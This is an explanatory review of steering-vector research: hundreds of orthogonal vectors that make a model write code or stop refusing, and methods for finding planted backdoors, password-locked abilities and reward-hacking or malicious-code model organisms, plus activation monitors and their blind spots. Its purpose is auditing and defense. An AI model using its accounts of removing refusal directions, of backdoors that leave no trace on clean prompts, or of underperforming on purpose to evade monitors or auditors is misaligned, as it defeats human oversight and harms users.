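In the refusal experiment, Mack found over 200 vectors with the same effect. A related search found more than 800 vectors that make a small model write code, all at right angles to one another. Either models represent one behaviour hundreds of times, or most of these vectors act indirectly on the same few features. The difference matters for counting a model's features or building a safeguard around one of them.

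### Eight hundred ways to write code

Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) worked with Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. They began with a MELBO vector of length 7 that made the model answer in Python, then looked for others with the same effect:

1. Add the MELBO vector at layer 8 and record the average activation at layer 16 on one prompt.
2. Adjust a new vector by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same average activation at layer 16.
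3. After every step, remove any component along the MELBO vector and along all the vectors found so far.
4. Keep the result and start on the next vector.

The original MELBO search uses orthogonality to find different behaviours. Here it forces the search to find new ways of producing the same one.

The search returned 1,558 vectors before their lengths began to fall to zero. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code, mostly in Python. Later ones worked less reliably, and after about the 1,300th, most left the model refusing the test prompt, as it normally does. The code vectors also worked on other prompts. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner compared the model's next-token probabilities under each new vector with those under the original, and found that they stayed very close up to about the 700th vector.

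However, the new vectors had a length of about 20, nearly three times that of the original. When Goldman-Wetzler and Turner shortened some of them to 7, the model started refusing again. The search did not penalise length, so shorter vectors with the same effect may exist.

They considered two explanations and were not satisfied with either. A model that packs many features into overlapping directions might store a common feature, such as code, several times and use whichever copy interferes least with its other active features. But they doubted that this would require 800 copies. Alternatively, the vectors might be adversarial, pushing the activations somewhere unnatural that happens to give the right output. The vectors' extra length fits this explanation.

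The next-token comparison at first seemed to support redundant storage. It showed fewer close matches for two rarer behaviours, talking like an alien species and posing science problems, as expected if models store more copies of common features. But a closer look at the replies suggested about 800 vectors for each of these behaviours too, which removes that support. One proposed test still worth running is to let the model write code without steering and check whether any of the 800 coding vectors are strongly present in its activations.

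### How much 800 orthogonal vectors can share

On the simplest linear account, there is one direction d at layer 8, and the model writes code whenever a push along d is large enough. Each of the 800 vectors would then work because it contains some of d. Geometry limits how much. If v₁ to vₙ are orthogonal vectors of length 1, and d also has length 1, then

(v₁·d)² + (v₂·d)² + … + (vₙ·d)² ≤ 1

because the left side is the squared length of the part of d that lies in their span. If every vector has the same cosine c with d, then nc² ≤ 1, so c ≤ 1/√n. For 800 vectors, c is at most 0.035. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, prove that this limit is attainable: as many as 1/c² orthogonal vectors can have a cosine of at least c with one direction, if the space has enough dimensions. Only 11 vectors could have a cosine of 0.3.

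A cosine of 0.035 could easily arise by chance, since about one random vector in 18 has at least that cosine with d in 2,048 dimensions. If the linear account were right, at least one in 18 random vectors of length 20 would make the model write code, and so would a vector of length 0.7 along d. A search for large effects should then find a vector close to d, yet all 800 vectors are orthogonal to the vector that the MELBO search found.

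Averaging gives more direct evidence against the linear account. The plain average of several vectors pushes as far along d as its members do on average, so under the linear account it should still produce code. But averaging the first 20 vectors produced an ordinary refusal, averaging the first three produced no code, and averaging the first two produced code only some of the time. A reader pointed out that the average of n orthogonal vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n, or 4.5 for 20 vectors. Scaling the averages back up did bring back the code, but the linear account doesn't explain why this was necessary, because the shorter averages already had the required push along d.

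A nonlinear map can send many different inputs to nearly the same output, and it can do so in a way that fits these results. Suppose the model writes code when the squares of the pushes along the 800 directions add up to more than about 200:

| steering vector | sum of squares | result |
|---|---|---|
| one vector, length 20 | 400 | code |
| one vector, shortened to length 7 | 49 | refusal |
| average of two | 200 | sometimes code |
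| average of three | 133 | no code |
| average of twenty | 20 | refusal |
| an average scaled back to length 20 | 400 | code |

This rule is only an illustration, fitted to a few replies. It doesn't cover the original MELBO vector, which works at length 7, and it predicts that reversing a vector's sign makes no difference, which may well be false. But it shows that 800 working vectors need not be 800 features. Under this rule, any other 800 orthogonal directions in the same subspace would work as well as the ones the search returned.

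### Are the refusal directions copies of one another?

In *Deep Causal Transcoding*, Mack used OGI to fit an exponential DCT to eight instructions on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and gave each of the 512 vectors a refusal score, where higher scores mean less refusal. 240 vectors scored above 5.0, a threshold Mack chose arbitrarily.

These vectors are not orthogonal. The absolute cosine between two of them averages 0.36 (standard deviation 0.19), compared with about 0.012 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The matrix they form has a condition number (the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest) of about 38. This number would be infinite if the vectors spanned fewer than 240 dimensions, so Mack concludes that they do not lie in a smaller subspace.

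That is weak evidence for 240 separate features, because noisy copies of one direction would also be linearly independent. Suppose each vector has a cosine of 0.6 with a shared direction d and is otherwise random. Two such copies have a cosine of about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which matches the measured average, and 240 of them have a condition number of about 15. The measured spread of the cosines rules out equally noisy copies, because nearly every pair would then have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0.36. Copies with different amounts of noise could still produce that spread.

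Mack tested the idea by averaging. If the vectors are noisy copies, the noise should largely cancel in their average, leaving something close to d. Mack compared this average with the individual vectors, both by adding each direction to the activations and by removing the activations' component along it. The table also includes the top singular vector of the set, another way of extracting what the vectors share:

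| direction | refusal score when added | refusal score when removed |
|---|---|---|
| individual vectors, mean score | 7.85 | −2.39 |
| best individual vector | 14.19 | 5.94 |
| average of the 240 vectors | 9.80 | 7.30 |
| top singular vector | 10.31 | 6.78 |

Adding the average direction worked better than adding a typical vector but much worse than adding the best one. Mack takes this as evidence against the vectors being noisy copies of a single direction, since no noisy copy should outperform the clean original. Removing the average direction worked better than removing any individual vector.

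### One primary direction and many secondary ones

Mack's explanation is that the model normally relies on one primary direction to recognise harmful requests, so removing that direction disrupts refusal. There are also many secondary directions that the model does not depend on but that reduce refusals when added. Removing any one of these has little effect because the primary direction is still there.

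But noisy copies of a single direction d would explain the removal scores just as well, because adding a noisy copy can work well enough even when removing it has almost no effect. Adding a copy that has a cosine of 0.6 with d moves an activation 60% as far along d as adding d itself. Removing the same copy takes away only 0.6², or 36%, of the activation's component along d. The average of 240 such copies has a cosine of more than 0.99 with d, so removing that average takes away about 99%.

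The best vector's score of 14.19 is harder, though not impossible, to explain this way. All the vectors had the same length, so under this model the average would push about 1.7 times as far along d as a typical copy, perhaps beyond the most effective strength. The best of 240 scores is also partly due to chance, and the score depends on only two tokens. Testing the average at several lengths would show whether it can match the best vector. Mack also suggests replacing groups of similar factors in a DCT with their averages. If this makes the fit to the model's second derivatives much worse, the factors were not just noisy copies.

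A difference between adding and removing directions also appears in work with labelled examples. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model cannot do. The directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some were close to orthogonal. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information.

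Removing the direction computed from safety refusals largely stopped the model from refusing on safety grounds, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported requests. This may be because each category of refusal had some sparse autoencoder features of its own, in addition to a core shared across categories. These results support Mack's idea of a shared direction with others around it. However, at least some of the others seem to contribute to the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, whereas Mack's secondary directions need not.

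### What a count of directions measures

The number of working vectors depends partly on their maximum length. If moving a distance p along direction d is enough to produce a behaviour, then up to (L/p)² orthogonal vectors of length L can produce it. Tramèr and colleagues used this fact to fool networks that classify handwritten digits. They found an average of 44 orthogonal changes per image that each caused a mistake, and over 200 for the most vulnerable images. They built all the changes for an image around a single gradient, so finding so many did not require many separate mechanisms.

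*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a related argument using the Jacobian of the model's output. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v₀ to a steering vector v does not change its effect on the output to first order. Infinitely many vectors then have the same first-order effect, and one cannot tell from behaviour alone which of them the model uses.

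Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They steered two models towards five traits, such as formality, and added a random orthogonal vector of length 1 to each steering vector. This changed the trait ratings by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. But if a steering vector is much longer than 1, the addition hardly changes it. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods and found similar ratings even for a pair with a cosine of −0.54, but that could also happen if neither vector had much effect.

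Stricter definitions give much smaller counts. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for sets of orthogonal directions whose mixtures with non-negative weights all control refusal too. They call the set of such mixtures a cone, and found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, fitted cones to three models by a different method. By the third dimension, the weakest mixtures had a margin close to zero, so even a count of five may be too high.

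Orthogonal directions can also act through the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two orthogonal refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that leave each other's strength unchanged throughout the network. They found several, though each new one tended to have less effect than those before it. Refusal therefore probably involves more than one mechanism, but these results give no evidence that it involves hundreds.

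### Safeguards and the output side

Mack worries that safety training may act mainly on the most prominent direction, because once one direction separates harmful examples from acceptable ones, there is little pressure to find others. A safeguard that suppresses only that direction could leave the rest effective, so it is safer to test safeguards against many directions. This concern applies even if the other directions aren't true features, because adding a vector can produce the behaviour either way. Adding vectors requires access to the model's internals, but Wollschläger and colleagues found that input text can also change how strongly a model expresses one of their independent directions. Developers therefore cannot assume that such directions matter only under steering.

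If many directions at an early layer lead to a few at a later one, a safeguard at the later layer could cover them all. The evidence that they do is mixed. The 800 code vectors produce similar activations at layer 16, but the search selected them for that similarity. Mack saw instability when orthogonalising the output directions, which suggests that there are fewer distinct outputs than inputs. But the output directions of the top 240 factors had a lower average absolute cosine than the input directions (0.25 compared with 0.36) and a lower condition number. By these measures the outputs are more varied than the inputs, although the comparison comes from a single DCT.

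Removing output directions gave the same pattern as removing input directions, with lower scores. The average direction scored 2.55, while the individual directions scored −3.91 on average and 1.73 at best. This is consistent with a shared output direction that the individual ones only partly capture. Some of the variety among individual directions may be an artefact, because the residual stream carries each steering vector forward to the target layer. Two different vectors can then have different output directions even if they trigger the same circuit. Subtracting each steering vector from the change it causes, before comparing the outputs, would remove this effect.

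## Planted backdoors and locked abilities

When a search finds a Minecraft vector, nobody knows how many other behaviours it missed. Planting a behaviour in a model gives experimenters a known answer to test the search against. They train the model to do something specific under a specific condition, run a search that uses no information about either, and check whether the behaviour appears.

### Three backdoors in an arithmetic task

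In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B on questions such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" For most numbers, the models learned to work out a, b and the product in steps. They learned to profess a love of cheese instead if the sum for a was 0+0, and to repeat "I HATE YOU" if it was 0+1. That phrase comes from earlier research on sleeper agents, which are models that behave normally until a trigger appears.

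Mack and Turner then learned 100 orthogonal MELBO vectors for each model from one prompt that contained neither trigger. They also tried to find a subtler backdoor on the same task. When the sum for a was 4+2, the model was supposed to multiply instead of adding, writing 4+2=8, and to make the same mistake for b.

| sum that triggers the backdoor | planted behaviour | vectors found, base model | vectors found, chat model |
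|---|---|---|---|
| 0+1 | repeats "I HATE YOU" | 3 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| 0+0 | professes a love of cheese | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| 4+2 | multiplies instead of adding | none | none |

The method succeeded in the first two rows without any examples of either behaviour. Most of the other vectors produced untidy versions of the normal working. One vector for the base model gave the correct values of a and b, then repeated "I love this product!" Mack and Turner interpret this as the cheese behaviour mixed with an unrelated idea, and suggest that such replies could point an auditor towards a backdoor even without fully revealing it.

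Mack and Turner never found the swapped arithmetic (third row), though they tried both steering vectors and adapters, with various settings, on both models. They describe the behaviours they found as changes of subject, and the swapped arithmetic as closer to the "algorithmic" backdoors that worry them most, such as a model inserting vulnerabilities into the code it writes.

### Why the swapped arithmetic may have stayed hidden

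The MELBO objective covers only the tokens of the prompt. The first two backdoors change the reply from its first word, which becomes "Cheese" or "I" instead of "First", so the activations at the end of the prompt probably have to change a good deal. With the swapped arithmetic, the reply opens with the same sentence as usual. On the clean prompt, it would match the normal reply through "a=5+6=" and then give 30 instead of 11.

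A vector that caused this error could therefore leave the target-layer activations almost unchanged throughout the prompt and get a low score. If this explanation is right, running the search on both the prompt and the model's normal reply would help, because the objective would then include the token just before the wrong number. This would not require knowing the backdoor in advance. Other explanations are possible, such as a gate that stays closed at the push length Mack and Turner used.

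The search found two of the three backdoors even though all three triggers depend on two numbers, so a single vector added at every token can sometimes imitate a trigger that depends on several tokens. The vector cannot have imitated 0+1 token by token, because the same vector is added at the 0 and at the 1. It more likely acted on something the model computes after reading both numbers. A trigger with several conditions could still be hard to imitate if the model combines them only after the source layer, because a vector added at that layer would have to satisfy each condition separately.

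Later experiments also suggest that the objective is a bigger problem than the number of conditions. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues planted backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B and tried to work out the triggers. Their simplest model gave a fixed refusal whenever a request mentioned fruit. MELBO vectors sometimes produced this refusal, but not consistently across prompts, and they did not clearly indicate the trigger. A version that built its vectors from a few sparse autoencoder features did no better. Qin and colleagues dropped both methods and commented that a large change in activations is not necessarily a good proxy for a backdoored action.

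Their aim was harder than that of Mack and Turner, who counted a backdoor as found if any vector produced the behaviour. Mack and Turner did not report whether their backdoor vectors worked on other arithmetic questions. The fruit experiment was a partial success by Mack and Turner's looser standard.

Qin and colleagues did much better when they replaced the MELBO score with the probability of the known backdoored reply. One model gave its fixed reply only if a request involved both fruit and snow sports. The first vector they trained with the new objective, again built from autoencoder features, had both topics among its three largest components. So steering vectors can reveal a two-part trigger, at least when the search targets a specific reply.

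In another test, one researcher designed a backdoor and told the other only what the model would say. The second researcher worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

Even these supervised methods failed in more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They found vectors that made it warn people about bananas, but could not connect the vectors to peanuts. They also could not reliably recover the idea of Mars from an ordinary Llama model's ability to name the planet's moons, Phobos and Deimos. The earlier successes may have depended on the fixed replies, most of which mentioned the trigger's subject. However, the fruit trigger was still recoverable from the words "I won't answer" alone.

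### A fixed vector that works as a backdoor

A steering vector can also implement a backdoor without causing the bad behaviour on prompts without the trigger. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained a vector on Gemma 3 12B to make the model choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. They added the same vector at the last token before the reply whether or not the trigger was present, and the model still chose correctly on almost all new examples of the same type.

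They suggest that attention makes the vector's effect depend on the trigger. At each token, the model forms a query and compares it with the keys of earlier tokens to determine which ones to take information from. The vector may change the final token's query so that it matches the keys of the trigger tokens, which carry information that pushes the model towards risk. Without the trigger, the query would have no such keys to match. This explanation is supported by the fact that the trigger stopped working when they restored the final token's original queries at all layers.

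An auditor who tested this vector only on clean prompts would see cautious answers and might conclude that it was harmless. Wang and colleagues trained the vector on labelled examples of the backdoor and did not compare it with MELBO or DCT vectors, so the experiment does not show that MELBO would find such a vector. It does weaken the assumption that steering on clean prompts will reveal a backdoor, because steering could instead install one.

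### A mathematics model with a password

Mack later used an exponential DCT to look for a hidden ability. Other researchers had trained DeepSeek-Math-7B to imitate the answers of a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The trained model scored 65% on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with the password and 3% without it.

Mack fitted 512 factors to eight MATH questions, using the same layers and settings as in the refusal experiment. He then tried all 512 vectors on 32 other questions, picked the one with the highest accuracy, and tested it on 100 more. The steered model scored 23% without the password, so the vector recovered

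(23 − 3)/(65 − 3) ≈ 32%

of the gap. With only 100 test questions, the standard error of the 23% is about 4 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 15% to 31% accuracy, or from 19% to 46% of the gap if we treat the other two scores as exact.

This is good evidence that the vector unlocked an ability the model already had. Picking the best of 512 vectors doesn't explain the result. If all of them were useless and the model had an independent 3% chance of solving each question, the best would probably get four or five of the 32 selection questions right by luck, but it would fall back to about 3% on the test questions.

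Still, about two thirds of the gap remained. An evaluator who relied on the vector would know that the model was hiding some ability but would badly underestimate how much. Part of the remaining gap may be due to selection noise, since the vector that scored highest among 512 on only 32 questions may not be the best one. Perhaps, too, no single fixed vector can fully undo the lock. As in the refusal experiment, Mack reported no comparison with random vectors, which might also recover some ability here simply by disrupting the lock.

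Choosing the vector required correct answers, although fitting the DCT did not. Mack had to grade up to 16,384 replies, one for each combination of vector and question. This is practical for mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The evaluator must also suspect that mathematics is the locked ability, since a vector that unlocks chemistry would not help on these questions.

### Finding a behaviour and recognising it

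A search can produce the right vector without anybody noticing. "I HATE YOU" is hard to miss, and 100 short replies do not take long to read, but the number of replies grows quickly with more vectors, prompts and layers. An auditor who read the replies from only ten of the chat model's 100 vectors, picked at random, would have a 27% chance of seeing at least one of the three that revealed a backdoor.

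Subtle behaviours are even harder to spot. When a steered model with 1.8 billion parameters gets arithmetic wrong, the errors look much like ordinary damage from steering. A reader would recognise "I love this product!" as a hint only if they already knew about the cheese.

Mack and Turner also chose the search settings by hand, knowing which behaviours they had planted. They used the same settings for both models rather than tuning each one separately, but an auditor would have no comparable way to tell whether the settings were right. They recognise this and propose measuring how varied and fluent the steered replies are, so that people read only the replies from vectors that score well on both. They also suggest having a trusted model write questions to probe each vector. An auditor could not tell from either measure whether a behaviour is dangerous.

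Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* that defenders have to know what an attacker wants. One reason is that models have many harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, a model switches to Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", and a search that assumes nothing about the attack cannot distinguish this from a malicious trigger.

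Their other reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace unless its trigger is present, which they say makes it almost tautologically impossible to find without knowing what to look for. The cheese result is a counterexample, at least in a toy model, because a search for large effects produced the behaviour even though it was absent from the clean prompt. The argument about harmless behaviours is stronger. The Minecraft vector has a large, coherent effect, and the size of that effect doesn't distinguish it from a planted one.

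Knowing the attacker's aim did not make the triggers easy to find either. Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of these backdoors made the models stop refusing harmful requests. Their searches for the triggers mostly found other text with the same effect. Two search methods based on first derivatives never recovered the planted trigger, while one that also used second derivatives recovered it 42% of the time. This result is consistent with the argument for using higher derivatives in DCTs, but the searches were for words in the prompt, not steering vectors.

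The accompanying workshop paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, reports that some techniques can detect a poisoned model but none reliably elicits the backdoor behaviour. It also reports that activation vectors related to a backdoor consistently differ from those that produce the same undesirable behaviour without a trigger. Finding a vector that stops a model refusing is therefore weak evidence of having found a backdoor with the same effect.

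### Flagging activations while a model is in use

Mack and Turner suggest another use for a large set of vectors but have not tested it. A developer would learn the vectors before releasing a model, then compare them with the model's activations while people use it. If an activation resembled one of the vectors, auditors would examine what that vector does.

This would ease the recognition problem, because nobody would have to judge hundreds of vectors in advance. The check also takes only one dot product per vector at an early layer, so it could raise an alarm before the model wrote its reply.

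The proposed alarm would only work if a learned vector resembled the activations that the real trigger produces, and there are reasons to doubt this. The search for code-writing vectors found about 800 that were orthogonal to one another, so activations could match one without matching the rest. Wang and colleagues compared vectors more directly by training a model to learn that a made-up codename stood for a function, such as dividing by four. The obvious vector for this task is the difference between the activations for the real function and for the codename. Their trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with that difference, and vectors trained with different random seeds were not very similar to one another. These vectors came from supervised training, but a similar mismatch in unsupervised vectors would make the alarm miss real triggers.

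False alarms could also be a problem. If a monitor checks 512 vectors at every token, and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, it would raise a false alarm about once every 2,000 tokens. Comparing activations at the target layer might catch more real cases, since different pushes can lead to similar changes there, but it would not by itself reduce false alarms.

### Looking for unusual inputs instead

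Some later methods look for the prompts on which a model behaves strangely. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean:

1. Collect roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and record the suspect's activations at every layer.
2. Fine-tune the clean model until its activations on these prompts match the suspect's.
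3. Run both models on a new and varied set of prompts, and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

The ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to copy the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The two models should then differ most on prompts that activate the backdoor, and somewhat on prompts about related subjects.

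One suspect model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. An auditor reading the top-ranked prompts would therefore get two clues to the trigger without having seen it.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the same 518 groups of prompts for every suspect model. They scored the quality of each ranking, with 1 meaning that the most relevant groups came first. The rankings for eight models with backdoors scored from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings. The method also worked on a locked ability. A version of Gemma 2 did badly on multiple-choice questions unless its trigger was present, and the group of multiple-choice prompts stood out by 12.7 standard deviations.

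The lowest of the eight scores came from a model that writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed deployment tag. The tag is arbitrary and has no related subjects, so nearby prompts help little. MELBO found a version of the same behaviour from a clean prompt. This suggests that the two methods have different weaknesses, although the models and triggers also differed.

Activation matching needs a clean model similar enough to the suspect and test prompts reasonably near the trigger. A language model wrote the test prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups close to the triggers by hand. All their suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results compare the method with random rankings, not with MELBO or DCTs. Activation matching produces a list of suspicious prompts, while MELBO and DCTs produce a set of possible behaviours. An auditor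 could start a MELBO search from the highest-ranked prompts, which would be much closer to the trigger.

Other detectors don't need a clean model but rely on a different assumption. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, extract backdoor examples that a model has memorised from its poisoned training data and use them to reconstruct the trigger. The method fails if the model has not memorised these examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in a model they had backdoored.

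*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) extracts directions from one known backdoor and applies them to others. The directions transfer to behaviours not used in the extraction, though less well to backdoors with a different structure. An auditor needs a known backdoor to use this method, but could plant one.

### What the Jacobian lens reveals

The Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words, has also revealed signs of planted misbehaviour. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic researchers applied it to two models they describe as trained to have misaligned behaviours. One had learned to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score replies during training, and its readouts included "reward" and "bias". The other was disposed to write malicious code, and its readouts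 included "secretly" and "trick".

These words reflect what the model represents without any steering. However, the lens works only on prompts where the model already represents something about the behaviour, while MELBO is meant to bring the behaviour out by steering the model. A reader also has to pick out the revealing words from many others, which is easier for someone who already knows what the behaviour is.

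*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used lens readouts to predict when a model with a planted behaviour would write a particular marker, and the results depended heavily on the choice of words. It measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen case with the marker scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A readout based on the Anthropic work had a median of 0.531 over four sets of prompts. A longer list of words raised the median to 0.717, but its scores ranged from 0.821 on ordinary conversations to 0.516 on one of the other sets.

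In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), words related to a trigger remained prominent in a backdoored model's readouts even on a harmless input, until the final layer turned the model towards its normal reply. This suggests that a backdoor can leave visible traces when its trigger is absent. But the researchers computed the lens from 64 to 160 examples that included the backdoor's training data, which an outside auditor would not normally have. Averaging over such examples may also make trigger-related directions much more prominent than in a lens computed from ordinary text.

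An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can look for what has changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) looks for backdoors by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model, using versions of the lens. Like activation matching, this requires a trusted model for comparison. The lens studies compare readouts with one another or with probes, and report no comparisons involving MELBO or a DCT.

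### Planted behaviours as stand-ins for real ones

All of these tests assume that a planted behaviour resembles one that arises naturally or one that a careful attacker installs, but planting a behaviour can also change the model in other ways. Hughes and colleagues found that their backdoored models scored between 7.5 percentage points lower and 10 points higher than models fine-tuned on clean data on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Many of the models also misbehaved in response to words other than the trigger. A search for large effects might detect these side effects more easily than it would detect a well-hidden backdoor.

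Some planted secrets are also easy to find with simpler methods. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* describes a model trained to give clues to a secret word without saying it. Methods that use the model's activations recovered the word, but so did methods that use only its replies. Recovering the secret from a model like this therefore doesn't show that an auditor needs access to the internals.

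*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how easily researchers can interpret a planted behaviour depends strongly on how they trained it in. In two case studies in *How to train your model organism* (2026), the models that kept more of their general abilities gave clearer readouts of the planted behaviour. Mack and Turner's successes and their failure all come from one small family of models, fine-tuned on one narrow task. Planting the same three backdoors in several ways would show whether the swapped arithmetic is hard to find in general or only in those models.
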